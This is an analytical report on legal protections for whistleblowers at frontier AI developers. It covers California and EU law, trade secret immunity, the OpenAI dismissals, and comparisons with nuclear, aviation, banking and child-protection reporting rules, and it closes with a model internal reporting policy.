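### The dismissal of an OpenAI executive

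In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had raised concerns about child safety and objected to the launch of a product that the Wall Street Journal identified as an "adult mode". OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to those issues and that it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she flatly denies. Sayidali and colleagues present the case as one in which almost nobody could prove retaliation.

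Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI might have had a genuine complaint to investigate while some people involved were glad to lose a critic. If a colleague did complain of discrimination, the law protected that complaint too, and the company could not ignore it just because the person accused had recently raised safety concerns.

Under California law, the executive would first have to show that her objections were protected. Raising them as part of her job would not disqualify them, but Section 1102.5 would require her to have reasonable cause to believe that the launch broke the law. Believing that the product was unwise or bad for children would not be enough. SB 53 would do little to help with a product that posed no catastrophic risk as the statute defines it.

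If she could overcome that obstacle, her position would be better than Sayidali and colleagues suggest. A dismissal within weeks would fall inside the 90-day period, and OpenAI would ultimately need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A court would want to know when the discrimination allegation first arose, who investigated it, whether the people who dismissed her knew of her objections, and how OpenAI had treated others after similar findings. An allegation recorded before she objected to the launch would help OpenAI a good deal, while a later one would support her case but wouldn't prove that the allegation was false.

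### Whether internal reports are riskier

AIWI warns potential whistleblowers that reporting internally may increase their risk, citing a finding by Stephen Kohn and others that more than 90% of retaliation cases involve people who reported internally. Judging whether internal or external reporting is riskier also requires knowing how many people took each route. The table shows three invented groups of employees in which 90% of those who suffer retaliation had reported internally.

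| Reported internally | Suffered retaliation | Reported only outside | Suffered retaliation | Riskier route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 90 (10%) | 50 | 10 (20%) | Outside |
| 900 | 90 (10%) | 100 | 10 (10%) | Neither |
| 900 | 90 (10%) | 200 | 10 (5%) | Internal |

Survey figures suggest that few people report only to an authority. The Senate committee cited a National Employment Law Project survey in which 38% of California workers had experienced a workplace violation. Of these, 10% reported it to a government agency and 47% told nobody. The other 43% told someone else, presumably their employer in most cases. If so, about four in five of those who told anyone told only their employer, and some of the rest probably told both their employer and an agency.

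Internal reporters would therefore bring most of the court cases even if both routes were equally dangerous. The survey does not show which route is more dangerous, though. It covers ordinary workplace violations rather than AI safety, and its finding that more than half of those who reported faced retaliation combines reports to employers with reports to agencies. Court cases are also an imperfect measure of retaliation, because many people who suffer it never sue.

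There is still good reason to think that an internal report can be dangerous. The employer usually learns about it at once but may never learn about a confidential report to an agency. AIWI also quotes advice from the National Whistleblower Center, which Kohn co-founded, that insiders should generally avoid internal channels, especially where company lawyers handle the reports, because those lawyers have to act in the company's interest. Kohn's law firm represents whistleblowers, so he sees many of the cases in which internal reporting went badly and few in which a manager fixed the problem.

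In California, the engineer in Case A is probably safest reporting to both Compliance and the Attorney General in writing, at about the same time, and naming the suspected violation in each report. This meets the company's reporting requirement, proves what the company knew, and means the engineer's protection doesn't depend on either recipient alone.

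## Confidential information, anonymity and the duty to report colleagues

Even if a company lets staff contact the authorities freely, its other rules can make doing so risky. An engineer who reports a skipped safety test to the authorities has to decide which files to attach, and some may contain trade secrets. A colleague who learns of the report has to decide whether to tell the company. The engineer's internal report may also reveal who contacted the authorities.

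### When a colleague finds out

OpenAI expects staff to report possible misconduct. Its examples include "unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including media leaks", exfiltrating internal information (listed under security) and taking documents outside its IT systems (listed under theft). Only the theft example has the exception "unless protected by law". An engineer who emails test logs to the California Attorney General arguably does all three, so a colleague could conclude that the exception removes only one of three reasons to report the engineer.

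Read as a whole, the policy probably doesn't require the colleague to report this. OpenAI also tells staff that they are always free to go to an outside authority without notifying the company first, so a disclosure to the Attorney General is hardly "unauthorized". But OpenAI doesn't explain this in the list of misconduct, where a colleague would look, and it tells staff who are unsure whether something counts to report it anyway. Guggenheim also had a good carve-out, but it was in a different document from the clause the firm was penalized for. OpenAI could fix the problem by adding one sentence that tells staff not to report a colleague for contacting an authority or a lawyer.

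If the engineer went to a newspaper instead, OpenAI expects the colleague to report it. California law generally doesn't protect the engineer, so the company can usually act on the tip. The position is less clear in the European Union, where the law protects some public disclosures, for example when an authority has failed to act in time. A colleague who recognises the engineer's words in an article can't know whether a regulator received the same information months earlier, so the company would have to find out before disciplining anyone.

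Suppose an engineer in Dublin asks a colleague to check a draft report to a regulator. The European Union's Whistleblower Directive calls such a colleague a "facilitator" and states that the colleague's help should be confidential. A company rule requiring the colleague to report the engineer would undermine this protection, and Article 24 forbids company policies that limit rights under the Directive. OpenAI promises worldwide not to retaliate against staff for helping someone else raise a concern, but it does not promise to keep their help confidential.

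A colleague who sees the engineer copying evaluation files to a personal account often can't tell whether they are meant for the Attorney General, a lawyer, a journalist or a competitor. A company can reasonably want to hear about this, since stealing secrets and gathering evidence can look the same. The colleague should describe what happened without guessing at the motive. The company can then find out which files left and whether they are secure before it asks who was supposed to receive them.

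### Acting on a colleague's tip

A colleague's tip is not normally retaliation in itself, because the laws restrain employers and people who act for them, but the company's response to the tip could be. Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code also protects employees whom the employer wrongly believes to have reported something. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), a law firm's guide for employers, cites *Diego v. Pilgrim United Church of Christ* (2014). A preschool teacher alleged that, after an unannounced state inspection, the director fired her for a complaint to the regulator that the director wrongly thought she had made. The appeals court let her claim proceed. A company that fires the wrong engineer on a mistaken tip could therefore be liable. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* (2025), the section also protects a suspected whistleblower's relatives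 who work for the same employer.

A company that intends to obey the law gains little from a tip that an engineer has contacted the Attorney General. It can't punish the engineer for the contact, and it can no longer argue in a later lawsuit that it didn't know, which may be its best defence. If it dismissed the engineer a few weeks later for an unrelated reason, California's 90-day presumption of retaliation might apply. Article 21 of the EU Directive creates a similar presumption, with no 90-day limit, for an employee who shows that they reported and then suffered harm, and the employer must then prove that it had justified grounds. A careful company would tell staff that it doesn't want such tips and would keep any that arrive away from the engineer's managers.

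Reporting to an authority does not protect an employee from discipline for other conduct. If the engineer sent a log to the Attorney General and the model's weights to a journalist, the company could dismiss the engineer for giving away the weights. It would need good evidence that it would have dismissed the engineer even without the report to the Attorney General. In practice, the company would need to keep the two disclosures separate throughout the investigation.

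### What an outside reporter may show

The main federal protection for disclosing trade secrets comes from the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. Section 1833(b), among the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* provisions, gives people immunity from criminal and civil liability under federal and state trade secret law if they disclose a secret:

- in confidence to a federal, state or local official, directly or indirectly, or to a lawyer;
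- solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

The immunity also covers documents filed under seal in a lawsuit. An employee who sues for retaliation after reporting a suspected violation can give the secrets to their lawyer and use them in the case, as long as the public can't see them. Contractors and consultants have the same immunity, though California's whistleblower laws exclude many of them.

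The immunity fits Case A, where the company skipped a test and reported running it, because both acts can violate SB 53. It does not fit Case C, where the engineer thinks a model is dangerous but nobody has broken a rule, because there is no suspected violation to report and the word "solely" makes it risky to invent one. According to LawAI, AI whistleblowers can therefore disclose trade secrets only to report violations of law, and only in confidence to the government, perhaps through a lawyer.

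Prosecution seems unlikely in Case C, even without the immunity. The federal crime of stealing trade secrets, which carries up to ten years in prison, requires intent to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner. An engineer who only wants to warn the Attorney General has no such intent. A civil lawsuit is a more realistic threat. SB 53 forbids retaliation if the danger meets its definition of catastrophic risk, and suing the engineer might count as retaliation, but the law does not expressly grant immunity from lawsuits.

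The federal immunity also does not cover breach-of-contract claims. A company can still argue that an employee broke a confidentiality agreement, and a court would have to decide whether enforcing the agreement was against public policy. Companies do use contracts in this way. Transformer reported that Facebook enforced an arbitration clause that barred Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting a book she had published criticizing the company.

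The immunity doesn't directly stop an employer from firing someone either, and California's general whistleblower law has a gap here too. Section 1102.5(g), in Justia's *2014 California Code* (2014), excludes employers' actions against employees who violate the confidentiality of trade secrets. The version on FindLaw, updated in January 2025, still contains this exclusion. Read literally, it would let a company fire an employee because their report to the Attorney General contained a trade secret. The employee could reply that a confidential report, which federal law expressly permits, does not violate the secret's confidentiality. That argument might succeed, but it would be better if employees didn't have to rely on it.

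SB 53's whistleblower section doesn't repeat the exclusion, so the test engineer has a stronger position than a salesperson who learns of the same skipped test and has to rely on Section 1102.5. Both can lower the risk by reporting that the test was skipped without describing the technology. A trade secret must have economic value because it is secret. The bare fact that nobody ran a promised test is unlikely to qualify, but a log that also shows how the company builds its tests might.

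The law requires employers to mention the immunity in any employee contract that governs trade secrets or other confidential information, or to refer in the contract to a policy on reporting suspected violations. A company that omits this notice can still sue the employee, but it can't recover punitive damages or legal fees under the Act. The notice may mislead staff with concerns like those in Case C, because it covers only violations of law. Anthropic's narrow carve-out for "potential violations of law" resembles the notice, which may be why the carve-out doesn't mention lawful dangers.

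Article 21 of the EU Directive goes much further. A person who reports under the Directive does not breach any restriction on disclosure, and is not liable for the report, if they reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach. This covers contracts as well as trade secrets. The protection still depends on a breach of EU law, so it has the same basic weakness in Case C, though the AI Act gives an engineer in Europe a better chance of identifying a breach.

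### Taking documents

Permission to show a document to an official doesn't always include permission to take it. The federal immunity expressly does not cover unlawful access to material. An engineer who opens an evaluation file they use every day is in a much better position than one who borrows a manager's password. Being technically able to open something doesn't always mean being allowed to, as the dispute over Jasmine Wang's access to an OpenAI executive's email shows.

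US courts have no single rule for employees who take evidence and mostly look at whether the employee behaved reasonably. In *Niswander v. Cincinnati Insurance* (2008), a discrimination case, a federal appeals court considered how the employee had obtained the documents, who received them, what they contained and why the employee handed them over. It also considered the employer's confidentiality policy and whether the employee could have preserved the evidence without violating that policy.

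The amount a whistleblower copies also matters. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against Mary Cafasso, who had copied almost eleven gigabytes of files while preparing a fraud case. The court saw some merit in excusing whistleblowers who take documents, but not when they take so many so indiscriminately. Charles Erhart, an internal auditor at a San Diego bank, also copied his employer's records and sent some to his mother for safekeeping, but in 2017 a federal judge let him argue that whistleblower law excused this, and a jury later awarded him $1.5 million.

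Few rulings address the federal immunity itself. Grimes's *Immunity Granted for First Time Under Defend Trade Secrets Act* describes a dismissed manager who had kept company trade secrets and disclosed some to her attorney. The court granted her immunity, but she had disclosed them under a court order, so the ruling is of limited help to someone who copies files before any lawsuit exists.

In Case A, the engineer should therefore take very little, perhaps the one log entry or message showing that nobody ran the test, and give it only to the Attorney General or a lawyer. Taking nothing and telling the Attorney General which file to demand may be even better, though somebody could delete the file first. In Case C, the Attorney General may have no power to demand the file if nobody has broken a law, so the engineer needs documents more but has less legal protection for taking them.

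Under the EU Directive, a whistleblower incurs no liability for obtaining or accessing the information unless doing so was a crime in itself. The Directive's preamble gives hacking and physical trespass as examples of such crimes, and says the protection can cover copying or removing documents in breach of a contract. The protection doesn't cover acts that were unnecessary to reveal the breach, so copying a whole server would be unwise.

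### Why companies guard this information

Companies have legitimate reasons to fear leaks, even if they can also use those fears as an excuse to silence staff. LawAI points out that if the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a developer could obtain a rival's model weights by hiring one employee who had access to them. Publishing details of a dangerous capability could also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce it.

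In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a republished New York Times article, reports that executives told staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and no customer or partner information had been taken. The theft supports OpenAI's strictness about documents, but the company's public silence shows why some staff might think that only an outside report will reveal a security failure.

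In its policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic asks people who report outside the company to avoid unnecessary confidential detail. This is a fair request, and whistleblowers can leave some material out without weakening their reports. They don't need to hand over model weights to prove that a company skipped a test. They can also report what a security flaw exposes and when managers learned of it without explaining how to exploit it.

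Complying is harder in Case C. If the engineer fears that a model can help someone make a pathogen, the most persuasive evidence may be the model's answer, which is also the most dangerous thing to pass on. The engineer could begin with the name of the evaluation, the score and the conclusion of the expert who checked it.

The company and the whistleblower may also disagree later about what was "unnecessary". EU law largely favours the whistleblower here, because the test is what they reasonably believed at the time. It also forbids authorities to use or disclose trade secrets from a report beyond what is needed for proper follow-up. An American employee who attached an unnecessary file would have less certainty.

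### How an internal report can undo anonymity

A named internal report can reveal that its author also went to the authorities. *Halliburton Company v. Administrative Review Board* (Fifth Circuit, 2014) concerned Anthony Menendez, who advised on accounting at the energy services company Halliburton. He filed a confidential complaint with the SEC in November 2005, and on February 4, 2006, he emailed the same complaint to the company's board under his own name. Four days later, the SEC told Halliburton to preserve documents, without naming its source.

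Halliburton's general counsel had seen the email and guessed that Menendez had gone to the SEC. He told managers that the SEC was investigating "the allegations of Mr. Menendez", and Menendez's boss forwarded the message to the work group. Colleagues began to avoid Menendez, who took leave and later resigned. The SEC closed its inquiry without recommending action against the company.

The Fifth Circuit upheld a finding that Halliburton unlawfully retaliated against Menendez under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act by identifying him to his colleagues as the person who had reported it. The court considered whether being named might deter a reasonable employee from reporting, and gave weight to the fact that Menendez's job depended on working with colleagues. He didn't have to prove a bad motive. An administrative judge had accepted that Halliburton meant no harm and that it thought naming him would show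 it was addressing his concerns.

The ruling would be useful to an engineer at a listed developer such as Anthropic, since safety work also depends on cooperation. But Menendez received only $30,000, and the ruling came more than eight years after he filed his retaliation complaint. Halliburton's audit committee had also promised confidentiality, except for disclosures "in the interests of the Company" that were consistent with its code of conduct. Staff should check such a promise for exceptions before relying on it.

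Anonymous reporting offers some protection, but a report's contents can still identify its author. OpenAI tells staff that it can't use metadata from its Integrity Line to identify them. But if an anonymous message quotes a file that only four people have opened, the file's access records could identify the sender more reliably than metadata would. The quarterly reports to directors that SB 53 requires add more readers. An engineer who wants to stay anonymous can reduce the risk by leaving out distinctive phrases and details that only one team knows.

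An anonymous report makes retaliation less likely but harder to prove if it happens. Someone who worries more about being identified than about winning a lawsuit has good reason to use the anonymous line and to keep a private note of the date and case number.

Article 16 of the EU Directive gives firmer protection. Without the whistleblower's explicit consent, neither the company nor the authority may disclose their identity to anyone except the staff authorised to handle the report. The ban also covers any information from which someone could deduce the identity, so it would have covered the message that exposed Menendez. Disclosure is allowed when the law requires it in an official investigation or court case, but the whistleblower must normally be warned first. Member states must also penalise breaches of this duty.

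OpenAI repeats most of these terms in its appendix for the EU. It promises staff elsewhere only that it will share information with a limited number of people who need to know it. Even under Article 16, a manager may still guess who made a report. The Directive partly allows for this by protecting people who reported anonymously if someone later identifies them and they suffer retaliation.

### Interviews and secrecy instructions

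When a company investigates a skipped test, it will probably interview everyone who knew about it. It can ask them to keep the interview confidential as long as they remain free to contact the authorities, as KBR had to make clear. Its questions can cause more trouble. The company might ask an engineer who has already gone to the Attorney General, "Have you discussed this with anyone outside the company?" The engineer could reveal the report, refuse to answer or lie, and the company might treat refusing or lying as misconduct.

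A fair investigator would start by telling witnesses not to mention any contact with an authority or their own lawyer. OpenAI's general policy does not include this instruction. It forbids retaliation against people who take part in an investigation, but an employee could reasonably wonder whether that protects someone who declines to answer a question.

Witnesses' conversations with the company's lawyer are often privileged, and Section 1102.5 does not protect employees from action by their employer for breaching that privilege or the confidentiality of trade secrets. The engineer can tell the Attorney General that nobody ran the test, but should get independent legal advice before repeating what the company's lawyer said about it.

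### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

In April 2024, Woo and Palazzolo reported in The Information that OpenAI had fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. It was not clear what they were accused of leaking. Aschenbrenner worked on the company's "superalignment" team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people.

In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Aschenbrenner said he wrote a memo in 2023 arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing model weights and other secrets. After a major security incident a few weeks later, apparently the theft from the internal forum, he sent the memo to some board members. He said leadership was unhappy about this and human resources gave him an official warning.

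According to Aschenbrenner, a lawyer for the company later questioned him about his views on AI and his loyalty. OpenAI searched his files and found that he had sent a document about future safety and security measures to three outside researchers for feedback. He said he had removed sensitive material and that colleagues often shared ideas this way. When he asked what was confidential, the company pointed to a passage about planning for artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 or 2028. It also accused him of not being forthcoming because he hadn't at first remembered who received the document.

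The two sides disagree most sharply about the memo's role in the firing. Aschenbrenner said the company told him that the earlier warning over the memo was why it was firing him instead of warning him again. OpenAI's spokesperson told the New York Times, in the report carried by The Star, that the company appreciated his concerns but "this did not lead to his separation". She added that OpenAI disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

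Aschenbrenner's version is much more detailed than OpenAI's public answer, which is too short to test. But it is his own account, given in an interview with someone he had known since college. He also said he turned down equity worth nearly $1 million because he would not sign an agreement restricting what he could say. This suggests he cared about being able to speak, though it doesn't show he was right about OpenAI's motives.

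California's general whistleblower law probably would not have helped him even if his account was accurate. Weak security is not necessarily illegal, so the memo may not have been a protected disclosure, and the three outside researchers were not an authority. SB 53 did not yet exist, and today it would protect such a memo only if the author was a covered employee with reasonable cause to believe that the weakness created a catastrophic risk or broke SB 53's transparency rules. Senator Grassley's federal bill would fit his case better, because it covers security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology.

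If a law had protected the memo, the remark about the earlier warning would have been strong evidence that the memo contributed to the dismissal. OpenAI would then have needed to prove that it would have fired him anyway for sharing the document. A court would probably have asked whether colleagues who shared similar documents kept their jobs, and why the company searched his files. An employer that searches months of a critic's messages is likely to find some breach of a broad confidentiality rule, so it should record its reason before the search begins and give the decision to someone the employee has not criticised.

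## Rules from nuclear power, aviation and banking applied to an AI company's policy

Nuclear plants, aircraft makers, banks and schools all depend on staff to report problems, and their rules are often stricter than anything an AI company imposes. Regulators and legislators in these fields still let staff go straight to an authority. Some of their rules would fit into an AI company's policy with little change, but others rely on a capable regulator, which AI mostly lacks.

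### Nuclear power

In its policy statement *Freedom of Employees in the Nuclear Industry To Raise Safety Concerns* (1996), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) said that workers at nuclear plants should normally tell their employer about a safety problem before they contact the agency, or at the same time. It expects this because the company that runs a plant is responsible for its safety and usually has the knowledge and resources to fix a fault quickly. But workers may go to the NRC whenever they think it should know about something, even if they have not told their employer.

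The NRC's draft included a stricter sentence, under which employees who went to the agency would still have had to inform their employer, except in limited circumstances. Some commenters thought this would deter people who feared retaliation, and the NRC deleted it. The NRC also warned companies that it would look closely at any case where an employer punished someone for taking a concern to the NRC but not to the employer. An AI developer would do something very similar if it dismissed the engineer in Case A, who found that the company had skipped a promised safety test, for telling the Attorney General but not Compliance.

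The policy statement creates no new obligations, but a binding regulation supports it. Section 50.7 of the NRC's rules, *Employee protection*, forbids retaliation against people who give information about possible violations to the agency or to their employer. The NRC can fine a company that retaliates or revoke its licence, and the Department of Labor can order the company to reinstate the employee with back pay. The regulation also bans any employment agreement that would "prohibit, restrict, or otherwise discourage" a report. A requirement that employees tell the company after contacting an agency would more clearly violate this ban than California's, which covers rules that "prevent" reports.

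In a 1986 letter to Duke Power, summarised in the NRC's *Employee Protection from Employers for Revealing Safety Violations*, the agency took the position that the law protected workers who reported only to their employer. Courts disagreed about this until Congress settled it in the workers' favour in 1992.

An internal report about a serious defect also has to reach the regulator. Under Part 21 of the NRC's rules, reproduced in eCFR's *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance* (1977), companies that build, run or supply nuclear facilities must evaluate any departure from requirements that might create a substantial safety hazard. If they can't finish within 60 days, they must send the NRC an interim report. If they find such a hazard, they must tell a director or responsible officer within five working days. That person then has two days to notify the NRC and 30 days to follow up in writing.

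Suppose AI developers had the same rule, the skipped test in Case A counted as a substantial hazard, and somebody documented it on March 1, 2027. The company would have until April 30 to evaluate it. It would then have to inform an executive by May 7, notify the regulator by May 9, and submit the written report by June 6. Executives who knowingly kept quiet could be fined personally. The engineer might never need to contact the authorities.

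These rules have not stopped retaliation. The NRC found in 2016, and confirmed in 2017, that workers at the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee were afraid to raise concerns, according to the Chattanooga Times Free Press' *Federal regulators say TVA willfully violated safety standards in firing nuclear engineers*. The plant's owner is the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company. The NRC (2020) then found that TVA had taken action against two employees who had complained about this kind of fear. One had used the company's official channels, going to its employee concerns programme, to managers and, during an internal investigation, to a company lawyer. NRC staff concluded that these complaints contributed to TVA's decision to put the employee on leave. TVA denied all four alleged violations, but the NRC fined it $606,942, as Nuclear News' *TVA fined over employee protection violations*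 (2020) reported.

Retaliation is also hard to establish, even for a specialist regulator. The NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* counts 261 allegations in total for 2024, with retaliation the largest category of concern. By the end of April 2025, the NRC had not substantiated any of the 2024 retaliation concerns, although most of those that merited investigation were still open. Of those that had closed, 83% ended because the person withdrew after the NRC offered mediation or an investigation. Some may have settled with their employer, while others may have decided the case was not worth pursuing. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Investigations Are on the Rise* (2026) found that the NRC investigated more retaliation cases in fiscal 2025 than the year before, but still far fewer than before the pandemic.

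### Aviation

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers do much of its certification work. Selected employees, called unit members, check designs and aircraft on the FAA's behalf while the manufacturer pays their salaries. Test engineers at an AI developer also judge their employer's product, but they do not act for a regulator.

The weakness of having Boeing employees represent the FAA became obvious after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Faulty sensor readings had caused a flight control system called MCAS to push the planes' noses down. The US House transportation committee found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that they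 had told the agency. In an internal Boeing survey of employees in this role in 2016, 39% of respondents had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. Neither the manufacturer nor the FAA may now forbid unit members to talk to FAA staff or ask for their advice. A supervisor at a maker of large passenger aircraft who interferes with unit members' work can face a civil penalty. Interference includes threats, harassment, and giving unit members other duties that conflict with their FAA work.

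The Act requires a unit member to report interference promptly to a designated office at the manufacturer, which must investigate and pass the report on to the FAA. The company therefore often learns of the interference before the FAA does, but it may not withhold the report.

Problems continued after the Act. In 2024, an expert panel created by the Act found that Boeing had reduced but not eliminated the opportunities for retaliation against unit members. Managers could still affect members' pay and layoff ranking. In September 2025, the FAA proposed $3.1 million in fines against Boeing. It alleged, among other things, that an employee had pressed a unit member to approve a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule, although the unit member had decided that the plane did not meet the standards.

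An AI developer could adopt aviation's right to talk to the regulator without waiting for a law to require it. It could tell everyone who evaluates models under its safety framework that they may discuss their results with the California Attorney General or the European AI Office without going through the legal department. Finding officials with the expertise to respond would be harder. A unit member can ask an FAA engineer whether a worry is justified, but few officials could answer the same question about a frontier model.

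### Banking in the United Kingdom

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) requires banks, insurers and large investment firms to run a whistleblowing channel that can handle anonymous reports. A non-executive director, known as the "whistleblowers' champion", oversees the channel. These rules are in chapter 18 of the systems and controls part of the FCA's handbook (SYSC 18).

These companies must tell their UK staff that they can report to the FCA or to the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' financial soundness. They must also make clear that staff need not report internally first and may report both ways at once. OpenAI does something similar voluntarily.

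SYSC 18 also bars companies from using a settlement agreement to ask a departing worker to declare whether they have made a protected disclosure, or to confirm that they know of nothing that could lead to one. This stops companies from discovering outside reports through paperwork that a worker signs to receive a payment.

The FCA's definition of a reportable concern includes breaches of the company's own policies. That would cover the engineer in Case B, who found only a breach of an internal rule on red-teaming. The company must take reasonable measures to prevent anyone under its control from victimising people who raise such concerns. The FCA's rule does not give the worker a right to sue, but the regulator can punish the company.

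Senior managers also have a personal duty to disclose appropriately any information that the regulators would reasonably expect to receive. If a head of safety at an AI developer had this duty and received an internal report about the skipped test, failing to pass it on to the regulators would put their own career at risk. The word "appropriately" is open to interpretation, and junior employees have no such duty.

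The best-known failure involved Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays. In 2016, the bank received anonymous letters that criticised a recent senior recruit and Staley's role in hiring him. Staley tried to find out who had written one of them, and the bank's security team sought help from a US law enforcement agency but never identified the author. The regulators fined Staley £642,430 in 2018 for failing to act with due skill, care and diligence, and he kept his job. An anonymous channel is of limited use if the people staff complain about can order a search for the author.

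### Child protection in California

Teachers, doctors and many other professionals in California must report suspected child abuse to the police or a child welfare agency. They must telephone as soon as practicable and send a written report within 36 hours. Each person has this duty individually, and telling a supervisor, school principal or colleague does not satisfy it.

Supervisors who impede a report or punish anyone for making it can be jailed for up to six months. Schools and hospitals can have internal procedures to keep managers informed, but these may not require employees who report to identify themselves to the employer. People who report are legally protected from lawsuits, and those who fail to report can be jailed. These rules make the outside report compulsory and the internal one optional, whereas AI companies generally ask staff to tell the company and allow them to tell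 an authority.

Some institutions still try to handle suspicions themselves. In 2012, a jury convicted a San Jose principal who looked into a pupil's account of a teacher's behaviour but did not report it. Prosecutors said the teacher went on to abuse another child. The principal may well have believed that questioning the teacher was the responsible first step, a kind of mistake the reporting rule exists to prevent.

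The drawback of mandatory reporting is that many reports lead nowhere. Child protection agencies in the United States screen out about half of the referrals they receive, and investigations can greatly distress families who have done nothing wrong. A similar rule covering every AI policy breach would overwhelm any authority with reports of late evaluations and missing paperwork. The rule would make more sense for a few clearly defined events, such as a false public statement about a safety test.

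### What AI lacks

| Sector | Expert authority | Officials on site | Standards set outside the company | Duty to report to the authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power | Yes, though it is losing staff | Yes, resident inspectors | Detailed technical limits | Companies and their executives must report serious defects |
| US aviation | Yes, but it relies heavily on manufacturers' employees | Some | Detailed design rules | Manufacturers must report certain failures and defects |
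| UK banking | Yes | Regular visits to large banks | Precise on capital, broader on conduct | Companies and senior managers must disclose what regulators would expect to know |
| Child protection in California | Yes, social workers and police | No | A legal definition of abuse | Individual professionals must report |
| Frontier AI in California | Very little | No | Mostly the company's own framework | Developers must report certain incidents and some risk assessments |

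NRC inspectors work at every operating US reactor site, so workers can raise concerns in person without contacting the agency's headquarters. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* says the agency oversees 95 reactors and spends thousands of hours inspecting each one, even those in the best category. The METR evaluators inside Anthropic have comparable access, but they are not government officials.

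Nuclear workers also have clearer standards for judging what they see. A plant's licence sets numerical safety limits, and a gauge shows whether the reactor has exceeded one. An AI developer may promise only "appropriate" testing in its safety framework. Few people in any government could check the engineer's judgement in Case C that a model is seriously dangerous.

Ganz and Koch wrote in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that AI expertise barely existed in California's government, although the Attorney General's office had announced that it was hiring an AI expert. They also cited a survey of employees at frontier AI companies by AIWI, Koch's organisation. Every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them, but Ganz and Koch did not say how many people responded.

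The same article points out that developers must publish a catastrophic risk assessment for each new frontier model but don't have to update it if they discover a new danger after release. California's SB 53 requires them to report critical safety incidents to the state, but a skipped test doesn't count as one. The law therefore has no equivalent of Part 21, which requires companies to report a serious defect to the regulator even if nobody has been hurt. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), also concludes that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and more information about serious incidents. The European AI Office is better placed because it can demand documents and evaluate models itself.

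The NRC is no longer quite the model it was, either. *Nuclear Power*, a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), found that the agency had a net loss of about 500 staff between July 2024 and June 2026. In a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), two senior Democrats, Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, noted that the NRC was revising 47 regulations at once and questioned whether it had properly assessed the combined effect on safety. A regulator can lose expertise within two years that took decades to build, so creating one for AI may not settle the problem permanently.

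While AI regulators have so few staff, employees have good reason to report a breach to the company as well as the regulator, because the company may be the only one able to stop a dangerous release within the week. This supports the NRC's approach of expecting employees to report internally without requiring it.

### A model policy

The following policy is for a large AI developer in California that wants a real duty to report breaches internally and is willing to limit that duty where it would deter outside reports.

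1. Report any suspected breach of our AI rules to Compliance promptly. If you report the matter to an authority under clause 2, you have also met this duty.
2. You may report a suspected violation of law, a serious danger to public health or safety, or anything else the law allows you to report, to any public authority at any time. You do not need our permission and do not have to tell us before or after.
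3. You may report to us anonymously through a channel that the board oversees. Nobody may try to find out who sent an anonymous report or who contacted an authority.
4. You do not have to report a colleague for making a protected disclosure, for speaking to a lawyer about one, or for helping someone else to do either. Our investigators will not ask you about this.
5. We will not discipline you for telling us late, or not telling us, about something you reported to an authority under clause 2.
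6. Leave model weights, working attack code and instructions for causing mass harm out of a report unless the authority has given you a safe way to send them. We will keep the records of every safety evaluation for at least five years, so you can tell the authority which records to request.

Clause 1 borrows from Part 21, which excuses a director from notifying the NRC if the director knows that somebody has already done so in writing. The fit is imperfect because under Part 21 the regulator already has the information, whereas here the company may still know nothing. The company will object that it can't fix a breach nobody has mentioned, and this is a real drawback, especially just before a release. The company can reduce the problem by adding, as the NRC does, that it normally expects staff to tell the company at the same time, and by pointing them to the anonymous channel. Threatening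 to dismiss someone who has told the Attorney General and still avoids that channel won't help, because they probably distrust the company a good deal already.

The second clause combines the FCA's rule that staff need not report internally first with the NRC's ban on agreements that discourage reports. Company lawyers may worry that an authority will act on a partial or mistaken account without hearing from them, but they can add context when the authority contacts the company. Executives may also fear that the words "serious danger" will lead staff to take every internal argument about risk to the government. OpenAI already lets staff take any concern to an outside authority without notifying the company, so the clause would require little beyond what a leading competitor has promised.

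The anonymous channel in clause 3 comes from SYSC 18, and the ban on trying to identify who wrote a report is a response to the Barclays affair. Ganz and Koch recommend a channel that is independent of both executives and the legal team, ideally under the board. Anonymous accusations can be malicious, and the accused can't easily answer them. But investigators can still check most facts without a name, for instance by looking for the test log, and can question the whistleblower through a two-way messaging system. The company can also discipline someone who knowingly makes a false report if their identity becomes known without a search.

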